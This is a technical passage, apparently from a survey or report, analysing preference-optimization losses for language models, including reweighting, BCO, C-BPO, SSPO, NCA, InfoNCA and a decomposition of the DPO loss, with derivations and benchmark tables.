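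Reweighting cannot correct for prompts that occur in only one set. If users never complain about poems, there is no bad poem to give a large weight to, so nothing offsets the upward push from the good poems. If a topic has only bad records, the correct weight is zero and the failures drop out of training. This can be common, as in HelpSteer2, where each prompt has either one good and one bad answer or two bad ones after the conversion to labels. Jung and colleagues report a class weight of 1.58 to balance the data, and if that is the ratio of bad to good records, about 23% of the prompts have no good answer. Those prompts supply more than a third of the bad records, and strict matching prompt by prompt would discard all of those records. The embedding classifier is less strict, because it gives similar prompts similar weights.

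My main objection to the method would be a practical one, if a report could object: it

 gives the least weight to failures in the very domain that needs work. The service in the example is bad at coding. After matching, coding prompts carry 20% of the weight on the good side and 20% on the bad side, so the training run is mostly about writing.

The prompt term vanishes whenever the two weighted sets have the same mix of prompts, so that mix doesn't have to be the one in the good records. A developer could weight the good records by $p^-(x)/p^+(x)$ instead, which makes both sets 80% coding. Another option is to choose a mix $q(x)$ and weight the good records by $q(x)/p^+(x)$ and the bad ones by $q(x)/p^-(x)$. For an even split, the rarer topic in each set gets a weight of 2.5 and the more common one 0.625. Each set of 1,000 records then gives about as much precision as 640 unweighted records,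 compared with 1,000 for the good set and 308 for the bad set under the original scheme. This choice spreads the loss of precision more evenly and gives coding half of the training signal.

### Unequal numbers of good and bad records

Unequal class sizes are a simpler problem than mismatched prompts, because they add the same constant to every logit. If the loss pools all records and 90% of them are bad, the ideal logit of every response falls by $\log 9=2.20$. A freely fitted $\delta$ would absorb this shift, but BCO's $\delta$ doesn't, because it stays at the midpoint of the two average rewards. At the start of training each record has a gradient weight of 0.5, so the net pull on the average reward is $0.1\times0.5-0.9\times0.5=-0.4$. As the rewards fall, $\delta$ falls with them and the pull continues, which lowers the probability of both good and bad recorded responses.

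Averaging the loss separately for each class removes the pull toward the larger class. On HelpSteer2, Jung and colleagues got the same effect for BCO by oversampling, or showing records from the smaller class more often, and for KTO by using a class weight. The two methods are equivalent on average, but oversampling also makes a batch less likely to contain no records from the smaller class.

The appendix gives $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad records in the KTO baseline, as 1.58. But under the paper's labeling rule, at most one of the two answers to a prompt can be good, so bad records were already the majority. If the code did what the appendix describes, bad records outweighed good ones by about 2.5 to 1. This may be a slip in the notation, but if not, it would handicap KTO in that comparison.

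Balancing also adds no information. If a hundred bad records are shown nine times each, the model still has only a hundred to learn from and may memorize them. Guo and colleagues tested PRO in an extreme case of this kind, with 1% of one label.

### Treating other people's writing as bad

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. In many datasets, however, "bad" only means that a response came from the wrong source. Ma and colleagues built their personalization method, C-BPO, for such data. It treats other users' writing as bad, then subtracts an estimate of the loss contributed by the good responses in that writing, which make up a share $\rho$ of it.

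The correction comes from positive-unlabeled learning, the branch of statistics that trains classifiers on known positives and a mixture of unknown cases. The subtraction also changes how hard the loss pushes on the user's own records. While the corrected loss on the others' records is above zero, a user's record with logit $z=r-\delta$ has a gradient weight of

$$\sigma(-z)+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\sigma(z)$$

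Under plain BCO, the weight is $\sigma(-z)$, which shrinks as the model learns the record. Here it never falls below the smaller of 1 and $\rho/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho=0.5$ the weight is 1 for each of the user's records, so the user's half of the loss becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The others' records then train the model only against text it has learned to classify as typical of the user.

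To estimate $\rho$, Ma and colleagues train a small classifier $g$ on embeddings to tell the user's records from other people's. They average its output over user records it was not trained on, average it over the other people's records, and divide the second average by the first. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.25. The estimate is exactly right if a quarter of the other people's records are indistinguishable from the user's and the classifier recognizes all the rest. If it mistakes some of the rest for the user's, the estimate is too high.

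None of the other users' records were written by the target user, so they aren't the true mixture that the theory assumes, in which some records are drawn from the target user's own distribution. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the mixture exists at the level of shared features, such as knowing how to write an abstract. In practice, $\rho$ is then a correction strength with a sensible starting value. They found that the best value was higher when they picked other users whose writing resembled the target user's, and lower when they picked those whose writing differed most.

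The experiments used five writing tasks, on which the average target user had between 261 and 1,297 past records. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user really wrote. The model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3:

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the user's records | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
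| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE (DPO with constructed negatives) | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

BCO and KTO did worse than fine-tuning without other users' data, so the false labels hurt more than the extra data helped. C-BPO beat BCO by 0.018 to 0.038. In the full results, C-BPO lost only once, to CoPE on topic posts, by 0.002 on a second measure, ROUGE-L, which rewards matching word order.

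Two further tests support the explanation that BCO penalizes what users have in common. When the other users' records came from the people most similar to the target user, the scores of BCO and KTO dropped, while C-BPO still outperformed fine-tuning. In a group of similar users, BCO training clearly lowered the probability of the other users' text, while C-BPO mostly preserved it.

The learning rate may explain some of the gap. All three binary methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while the fine-tuning runs used $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. At such a low rate, a loss whose gradient on the user's records persists has an advantage over one whose gradient fades.

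C-BPO also doesn't correct for differences in prompts. If the target user writes mostly about gardening and the others don't, the classifier can score gardening prompts as good, as it did with writing prompts in the first example. Combining the correction with distribution matching would be a natural step. Privacy is a harder obstacle because the method needs other users' raw writing in one place, which Ma and colleagues name as a limitation. The paper appeared at ACL in July 2026 with "Preference-Corrected" in its title changed to "Preference-Calibrated".

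### Labels that the model assigns itself

Most answers in a chat log have no rating at all. Semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO), from Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, uses a small number of human comparisons to label a large number of unrated single responses. Its score does not involve a reference model. It is ten times the average log-likelihood per token, a form borrowed from SimPO, an earlier method for paired data:

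$$q(x,y)=\frac{10}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x)$$

On each batch, SSPO does the following:

1. It computes the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in the human pairs and fits a smooth curve to each group.
2. It finds the threshold $\hat\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest responses under those curves, and smooths it with a moving average.
3. It labels each unrated response good if its score lies above the threshold and bad if it lies below.
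4. It adds a paired loss on the human comparisons to a classifier loss on the self-labeled responses.

The total loss is $w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unrated}}$. The paired loss is $-\log\sigma(q(x,y_w)-q(x,y_l)-2)$. The unrated loss is the classifier loss with $q-\hat\delta$ as its logit, multiplied by an assumed share of good (or bad) responses, which is 0.5 by default. The weight $w$ starts near 1 and decays to the share of pairs in the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unrated responses, $w$ ends at 0.03, so by then training relies almost entirely on the model's own labels.

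With such labels, a response labeled good always has a logit above zero under a classifier loss, so its gradient weight, $\sigma(\hat\delta-q)$, is at most 0.5 and is largest right at the threshold, where the label is least certain. (Lee and colleagues describe the signal as strong far above the threshold, but their formula makes it weak there.) Each update moves a response further from the threshold on the side it was already on, so training tends to reinforce early mistakes. Decaying $w$ slowly guards against this by giving the human pairs time to separate good from bad before the self-made labels take over.

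Lee and colleagues prove that if the scores of preferred and rejected responses are far enough apart, a threshold separating all the preferred responses from all the rejected ones exists with high probability. This condition is demanding. With 611 pairs and a spread of 1 in each group's scores, the two averages must be about 8.7 apart to guarantee such a threshold with 90% probability. In their own plots, the scores overlap heavily early in training. The theorem can therefore serve only as a conceptual foundation, which is how they present it.

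The single threshold also brings back the problem of prompts, in a worse form, because SSPO doesn't subtract the reference model's log-likelihood as BCO does. That subtraction removes most of the effect of how predictable a text is. Without it, a recipe in standard wording can score above an original short story because its words are easier to predict. The threshold comes from a dataset of pairs (UltraFeedback), and SSPO applies it to unrated responses from a different dataset (UltraChat), so any difference in predictability between the two affects the labels.

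The headline results look impressive all the same. Lee and colleagues measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo judges the answers, with a correction for length. Training Mistral-7B on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback's pairs gave these scores:

| Method | Unrated responses | 1% of pairs | 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | not used | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| KTO | not used | 16.4 | 18.8 |
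| SimPO plus fine-tuning | all treated as good | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning | all treated as good | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | labeled by threshold | 26.7 | 30.0 |

The fourth row, which Lee and colleagues report in an appendix, shows results for DPO on the pairs plus ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same unrated responses, without trying to tell good from bad. With 1% of the pairs, SSPO beats plain DPO by 9.7 points, but 9.5 of those come from using the extra data. The threshold adds only the other 0.2 points, or 0.5 points with 10% of the pairs. UltraChat's responses are mostly decent, so treating them all as good does little harm. A threshold ought to help more on a log of real answers of mixed quality, but the paper does not test this.

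SSPO's advantage also depends on the model. With Llama-3-8B and 1% of the pairs, SSPO scored 14.8 and SSRM, an older semi-supervised method, scored 14.9.

A toy experiment with GPT-2-small, in which the shorter of two words is the preferred answer, gives a cleaner test because the experimenters know every true label. With 10 pairs and 1,000 unrated responses, SSPO reached 84% accuracy against 74% for DPO. With 100 pairs, SSPO led 96% to 85%, and with 10,000 the two methods were level. Lee and colleagues also swapped the labels of half the pairs, which removed all information from the pairs about which word was better, but SSPO still scored 76% with 10 pairs and 56% with 100. The 76% must come from something other than the preferences, possibly the choice of settings on validation data, and the same source may have contributed to the scores with correct labels.

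## Noise contrastive alignment: guessing which model wrote a response

A classifier that separates good responses from bad ones needs a boundary, such as BCO's shift or SSPO's threshold. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), from Chen and colleagues, instead trains the classifier to guess whether the ideal policy or the reference model wrote a response. The correct answer already accounts for the prompt constant, so NCA needs no shift, but it needs several scored responses to each prompt.

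### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

The idea comes from statistics. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) studies models that give every outcome a score but not a probability, because the sum needed to turn scores into probabilities is too large to compute. The method generates artificial samples, called noise, from a distribution with a known formula and trains a logistic regression to tell them apart from the real data.

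Let $p_d$ be the unknown distribution of the data and $p_n$ that of the noise, and mix equal numbers of each. The chance that an outcome $u$ is real is then

$$\frac{p_d(u)}{p_d(u)+p_n(u)} = \sigma\big(\log p_d(u) - \log p_n(u)\big)$$

The classifier's best logit is the log-ratio of the data distribution to the noise distribution, so we can calculate the data distribution from the classifier if we know the noise distribution. For example, if the noise distribution gives each of four letters a probability of 25%, and the trained classifier gives an "a" a 2/3 probability of being real, the odds are 2 to 1, so "a" makes up $2\times0.25=50\%$ of the real data.

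The method replaces the missing sum with a learned parameter, $c$, added to the logarithm of every score. Maximum likelihood cannot learn $c$, because raising it increases the likelihood without limit. In the classification task, setting $c$ too high makes the classifier label noise as data, so the loss is lowest at a finite $c$. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the only optimum is the true distribution, provided the noise can produce everything the data can. The learned distribution then sums to one without a constraint.

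In noise contrastive estimation, the noise should be easy to sample, have a known probability formula and resemble the data, since the model learns little from an easy classification task. A reference model meets all three conditions when the responses of an ideal policy serve as the data and that policy is a reweighted version of the reference model.

### Putting the ideal policy in the place of the data

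Chen and colleagues start from the KL-penalized optimum. They call the penalty's coefficient the reward temperature, written $\tau$ here, and keep $\beta$ for the scale of the implicit reward. The ideal policy is then $\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\tau}/Z(x)$, where $r^*$ is a rater's score and $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one.

Now toss a fair coin to decide whether $\pi^*$ or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes a response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ideal policy wrote it is

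$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\tau}-\log Z(x)\right)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, gives $\sigma(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, which is $\sigma(r)$ when $\beta=1$. The logit is therefore the implicit reward, with no offset. This requires $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ to hold without a normalizing constant, so that $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}=1$. A reward that meets this condition is *self-normalized*. A language model's implicit reward always meets it at $\beta=1$, because the model's probabilities sum to one.

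In the toy case, the ideal policy raises A from 0.50 to 0.73 and lowers B from 0.50 to 0.27. The implicit reward of A is 0.38, and $\sigma(0.38)=0.59$. This was too low for the probability that raters approve A, but it is exactly the probability that the ideal policy wrote A, since $0.73/(0.73+0.50)=0.59$.

Cross-entropy for this task needs samples from both models, and nobody can sample from $\pi^*$. Importance weights solve the problem. An average over $\pi^*$ equals an average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in which each response counts $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}=e^{r^*/\tau}/Z$ times:

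$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r^*(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}\log\sigma(r(x,y))+\log\sigma(-r(x,y))\right]$$

Each response is now treated as a sample from both the ideal policy and the reference model. A has a weight of 1.46 and B a weight of 0.54 as samples from the ideal policy, and each has a weight of 1 as a sample from the reference model.

### The loss for K scored responses

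With $K$ responses to a prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate $Z(x)$ from the same responses. The weights then become a softmax of the scores, which means each exponentiated score divided by their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(r_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-r_i)\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r^*_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r^*_j/\tau}}$$

The first term raises the implicit reward of a response and the second lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero shows where they balance:

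$$w_i\,\sigma(-r_i)=\frac1K\,\sigma(r_i)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_i=\log(K w_i)$$

A response whose weight is above the average of $1/K$ should become more probable than it was under the reference model, and one below the average less probable. Four responses with scores of 8, 7, 5 and 3 at $\tau=1$ come out like this:

| Score | Weight $w_i$ | Balance point $r_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.702 | 1.03 |
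| 7 | 0.258 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.035 | −1.97 |
| 3 | 0.005 | −3.97 |

With one response, the weight is 1 whatever the score, so the loss is minimized when the implicit reward is $\log 1=0$. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so the gradients of the two loss terms cancel and the model learns nothing. If other training moved the reward away from zero, this loss would move it back. The score has no effect because it is also used to estimate $Z(x)$, so it cancels out. The same happens with a single response in the value-free methods when they estimate $Z(x)$ with a plain average of exponentiated rewards.

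The same happens when all $K$ responses have the same score. Ten thumbs-up answers to one prompt give ten weights of 0.1 and ten balance points of zero, and so do ten thumbs-down answers. NCA can therefore use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels only on prompts that have both, while BCO can learn from a single labeled response because its classifier separates good responses from bad ones directly.

For a preferred and a rejected response, let $\tau$ go to zero, so that the preferred one gets all the weight:

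$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The preferred response now settles at $r_w=\log 2\approx0.69$, where its probability of coming from the ideal policy is 2/3. The rejected response never settles, because its gradient weight, $\tfrac12\sigma(r_l)$, shrinks as $r_l$ falls but never reaches zero, so the loss keeps pushing $r_l$ down without a lower bound. In effect, this is the plain classifier loss with softened labels, since the preferred response counts as one "good" example and half a "bad" one.

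Jung and colleagues misprint this loss in their comparison of BCO with NCA. They leave out the minus sign inside the sigmoid of the last two terms, so a developer who copied their formula would train the model to make the rejected response more probable. But they are correct in their main objection, that NCA needs several responses per prompt and so can't learn directly from ordinary user feedback.

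### InfoNCA: picking the ideal response out of K

Chen and colleagues also derived a sister method, InfoNCA, from a different guessing game. The ideal policy writes one of $K$ responses, the reference model writes the other $K-1$, and the classifier has to find the odd one out. The probability that response $i$ is the ideal policy's is its importance weight divided by the sum of all $K$ weights. Each weight contains the same $1/Z(x)$, which cancels and leaves $w_i$. The loss is the cross-entropy between these weights and the model's own softmax:

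$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

With $K=2$ and $\tau\to0$, the preferred response gets a weight of 1, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, which is DPO. Chen and colleagues therefore derive DPO without the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) derives a similar loss by treating the rejected responses as samples for estimating the normalizing constant. This derivation gives a rule for choosing rejected responses, and the paper's method, MC-PO, picks them with a sampling procedure.

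The two losses use the same weights but constrain the rewards differently. Adding the same number to all $K$ rewards leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged, so $r^*/\tau+C(x)$ is optimal for any $C(x)$. NCA's only optimum is $r^*/\tau-\log Z(x)$. Chen and colleagues call InfoNCA's rewards relative and NCA's absolute.

### Why both likelihoods can fall under DPO

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three possible responses, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference model. The training data contain one comparison, in which people prefer B to A, and C never appears.

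Consider two policies that a training run might reach, with $\beta=1$:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | NCA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Policy 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| Policy 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.11 |

Both policies make B four times as likely as A, so DPO's loss is the same for both. But Policy 1 makes the preferred response less likely than before and gives most of its probability to C, which nobody has rated. NCA's loss is lower for Policy 2.

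DPO's gradient pushes the probabilities of the two responses in opposite directions, so something else must explain why both fall. One cause is that the same network parameters produce both responses. Two answers to one question often share much of their wording, so an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. DPO does not counteract this as long as the gap between them keeps growing. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which DPO takes probability away from every response except the one the model is already most confident about. Guo and colleagues derive a formal account from their split of the DPO loss.

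A run in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how far this can go. It trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs from a dataset of human preferences, and recorded the average log-likelihoods:

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The preferred responses lost 61 nats and the rejected ones 178. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than anyone would use in practice, but it is typical for both kinds of response to become less likely. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

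NCA counters the fall by pulling the preferred reward back up whenever it drops. At the start of training, its gradient points the same way as DPO's but is half the size, with a weight of 0.25 on each response. For a pair whose rewards have drifted to −2 and −4, DPO gives each response a weight of 0.12, whereas NCA gives the preferred one 0.82 and the rejected one 0.01. These are almost the weights that the plain classifier loss gives without BCO's shift. Jung and colleagues want the average reward to fall, but Chen and colleagues consider a falling preferred likelihood a fault because it contradicts the objective of supervised fine-tuning.

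The fall in the preferred responses' likelihood may be less alarming than it seems. Im and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell furthest in a response typically lost about 10. A few outliers account for much of the lost likelihood, which would explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred ones less probable. Im and colleagues kept DPO's loss and added a penalty when the combined probability of the two recorded responses, adjusted for length, moves away from its starting value. On the same model, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. The penalty constrains the total for the pair, whereas NCA constrains each response separately.

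### What is left of the theory when β is not 1

The derivation of NCA requires $\beta=1$, but Chen and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.1 in their main experiments. The logit is then $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and to reach NCA's balance points, the policy would have to equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta$ below 1, the required probabilities sum to more than one. In the toy case, A would need a probability of 1.07 at $\beta=0.5$ and of 22 at $\beta=0.1$.

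The lowest loss that a real policy can reach is therefore a compromise. InfoNCA does not have this difficulty, since its free constant absorbs the normalization and its optimum is exactly $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r^*/(\tau\beta)}$, rescaled to sum to one. With $\tau=1$, the odds of A over B at the optimum are

| $\beta$ | InfoNCA | NCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | about 1,000 |

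So at a small $\beta$, NCA no longer targets the ideal policy for temperature $\tau$ but a much sharper one, though not as sharp as InfoNCA's. We can then conclude little about the final model from the theorem of Chen and colleagues, but the direction of each push, the need for several responses and the anchor at zero do not change.

A smaller $\beta$ also lets the preferred response's log-likelihood rise further before it reaches the ceiling. A reward of $\log 2$ corresponds to a rise of 0.69 nats at $\beta=1$, 6.9 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 69 nats at $\beta=0.01$. A response with a log-likelihood of −40 can't rise by 69 nats, because its probability would exceed one. Short responses therefore never reach the ceiling at $\beta=0.01$.

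*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how to run the paired version in Hugging Face's TRL library by setting the DPO trainer's loss type to "nca_pair", and uses $\beta=0.01$ in its example. The first term in the loss keeps the likelihood of the preferred response up, while the two penalty terms push the likelihood of both responses down. The guide is therefore wrong to say that the penalty terms prevent the collapse in likelihood.

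### The experiments of 2024

Chen and colleagues first tested the case for which they designed NCA, scored responses. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. Their DPO baseline paired the best response with a random other one. Two more DPO runs used all four responses, by pairing the best with each of the others or by using all six possible pairs. GPT-4 scored answers on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on AlpacaEval. People also compared each model's answers with those of the baseline:

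| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA had the best automatic scores, and NCA had the best human ratings. But NCA scored slightly below one-pair DPO on AlpacaEval, and human raters liked DPO trained on pairs of the best response with each of the others almost as much as NCA. These results are weak evidence that the InfoNCA and NCA losses are better than DPO's.

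More responses per prompt helped. Chen and colleagues kept the best response and varied the number of worse ones. The average score over both methods and both tests, with MT-bench rescaled to 100, rose from 81.9 with two responses per prompt ($K=2$) to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. NCA alone gained 2.0 points on the rescaled MT-bench and 0.4 on AlpacaEval.

They attribute the improvement to using all the information in the scores, but their default settings use little of it. At $\tau=0.01$, a lead of half a point multiplies a response's weight by $e^{50}$. Even if the code rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the factor would be about 150. Nearly all the weight goes to the top response, or to several if they tie, and the remaining scores have almost no effect. The gain more likely comes from having extra responses for training to make less likely.

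The four responses also came from various models, while the theory assumes that the reference model wrote them. The probability of generating a response multiplies both terms of the loss, so it cancels at each balance point. But using other models' responses does change the estimate of $Z(x)$. If those models write better answers than the reference model, the estimate is too high and every balance point is too low.

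The result that drew attention to NCA came from paired data on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained on 220,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems, together with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They used $\beta=0.1$ for every method. These are the results for Mixtral-8×7B, a larger open model, after fine-tuning on UltraInteract's preferred responses:

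| Test | Before alignment | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| LeetCode (coding) | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| MATH | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| Average of eight tests | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

NCA scored 7.8 points higher than DPO, but NCA improved the starting model by only 1.6 points, while DPO made it worse by 6.2. On the smaller Mistral-7B, the average rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with NCA and to 25.5 with DPO. NCA's gain is much larger here, but this model had not been fine-tuned on UltraInteract first. Since NCA raises the likelihood of preferred responses, ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct solutions could have produced part of this gain, and Chen and colleagues report no such baseline.

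They also plotted the likelihood of the preferred responses during training, which fell with DPO and rose with NCA on both paired and scored data. They hypothesize that this explains the gap on reasoning tasks, where the preferred response is often the correct answer and moving away from it hurts accuracy. For general chat, where a preferred response is only the better of two, they suggest DPO may be more suitable.

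Chen and colleagues tested whether the frozen reference model matters by replacing the log-ratio with the policy's log-likelihood alone. The MT-bench score fell to 5.82 for NCA and 4.65 for InfoNCA, both below the starting model's 6.45. Without the reference model, the classifier has no noise distribution to compare against. For NCA, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.39 to 3.32.

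### Later tests, 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues also reported that NCA tolerates a wider range of settings than DPO, which collapsed in some of their runs. The clearest later support comes from speech. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained CosyVoice, a model that writes speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred responses were real recordings and the rejected ones were the model's own output. The word error rate, measured by transcribing the generated speech, was 3.87% before training. The last two columns give the change in log-likelihood per token:

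| Method | $\beta$ | Word error rate | Real recordings | Model's own speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | −0.35 | −1.45 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | −3.47 | −22.30 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | +0.03 | −0.42 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | +0.06 | −7.08 |

Lowering $\beta$ badly damaged the DPO model but not the NCA model. The last column shows the effect of the missing lower bound. At $\beta=0.01$, NCA made each token of the model's original speech about 1,000 times less likely on average, but the word error rate did not get worse.

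When Vu and colleagues replaced the real recordings with speech from a stronger synthesizer, the ranking reversed. At $\beta=0.1$, the word error rate was 3.27% with DPO and 3.62% with NCA. DPO had again lowered the likelihood of the preferred speech, by 0.32 nats per token, while NCA had raised it by 0.04. So keeping the preferred likelihood up doesn't guarantee a better model, and likelihood curves alone are not enough to support Chen and colleagues' hypothesis about reasoning.

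The strongest challenge comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). They tuned each method separately, over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, whereas Chen and colleagues had used a single $\beta$ for their reasoning tests. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Losses that compare two responses did better than losses that, like NCA, score each one separately, and this distinction mattered most. They confirmed this with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, the kind of task on which NCA was supposed to do better. They trace the gap to biases specific to each prompt, and find that it appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

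NCA is still used for reasoning. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used it as the loss for training on long mathematical solutions, with 4,134 pairs and $\beta=0.1$. Over eight tests, NCA on the full dataset raised the average score by 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.9 on the 3B model, 1.6 on the 7B model and 1.0 on Qwen3-4B. The standard deviation between training runs on the smallest model was 0.6 points, so the 0.5-point gain could be noise. On that model, SimPO raised the average by 1.1 points and KTO by 0.1, and Wu and colleagues did not test DPO.

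Their own method, SAGE, uses the fact that NCA's loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each response. It scores each response by the square of its gradient divided by the curvature of its loss, and trains only on the pairs that score highest. These are mostly pairs that the model gets confidently wrong. Selecting pairs this way raised the average gain on the 7B model from 1.6 points to 4.0, adding more than NCA had on its own.

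## Splitting the paired loss into a single-response part and a label-free part

NCA scores responses separately by changing the classification task. In developing PRO, Guo and colleagues instead kept DPO's loss and worked out how much of it requires paired responses.

### The identity behind the split

Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. A model with distribution $\mu$ writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$. Let $z = r(y_1)-r(y_2)$ be the difference in implicit reward. Averaged over raters, the DPO loss on this pair is minus the left side of

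$$p\log\sigma(z)+(1-p)\log\sigma(-z)=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big[\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(z)+\log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$, the first bracket on the right is $z$, so the raters' verdict $p$ multiplies a difference of rewards, with no sigmoid. The second bracket does not contain $p$. Up to a constant, half of it equals the negative KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(z)$.

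Now average over all pairs. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both $p-\tfrac12$ and $z$, so the average of $(p-\tfrac12)(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$ is twice the average of $(p-\tfrac12)\,r(y_1)$. Holding $y_1$ fixed and averaging over its opponents gives the score

$$s(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tfrac12$$

which is the chance that $y$ beats a random response, minus one half. The result is Theorem 3.1 of the PRO paper. In the limit of unlimited data, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

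$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{fair coin}\,\|\,\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

Guo and colleagues call the first term the optimizer and the second the regularizer. The KL term equals $\log\cosh(z/2)$, which is about $z^2/8$ when the difference in reward is small and about $|z|/2$ when it is large.

In the toy case from the start, responses A and B are equally common, and 73% of people prefer A. Half of A's random opponents are A itself, so $s(A)=0.5\times0.73+0.5\times0.5-0.5\approx0.116$, and $s(B)\approx-0.116$. The optimizer pushes the rewards apart with a constant force of 0.058, and the regularizer pulls them together with a force of $0.125\tanh(z/2)$. The two forces are equal at $z=1$, which is the DPO solution.

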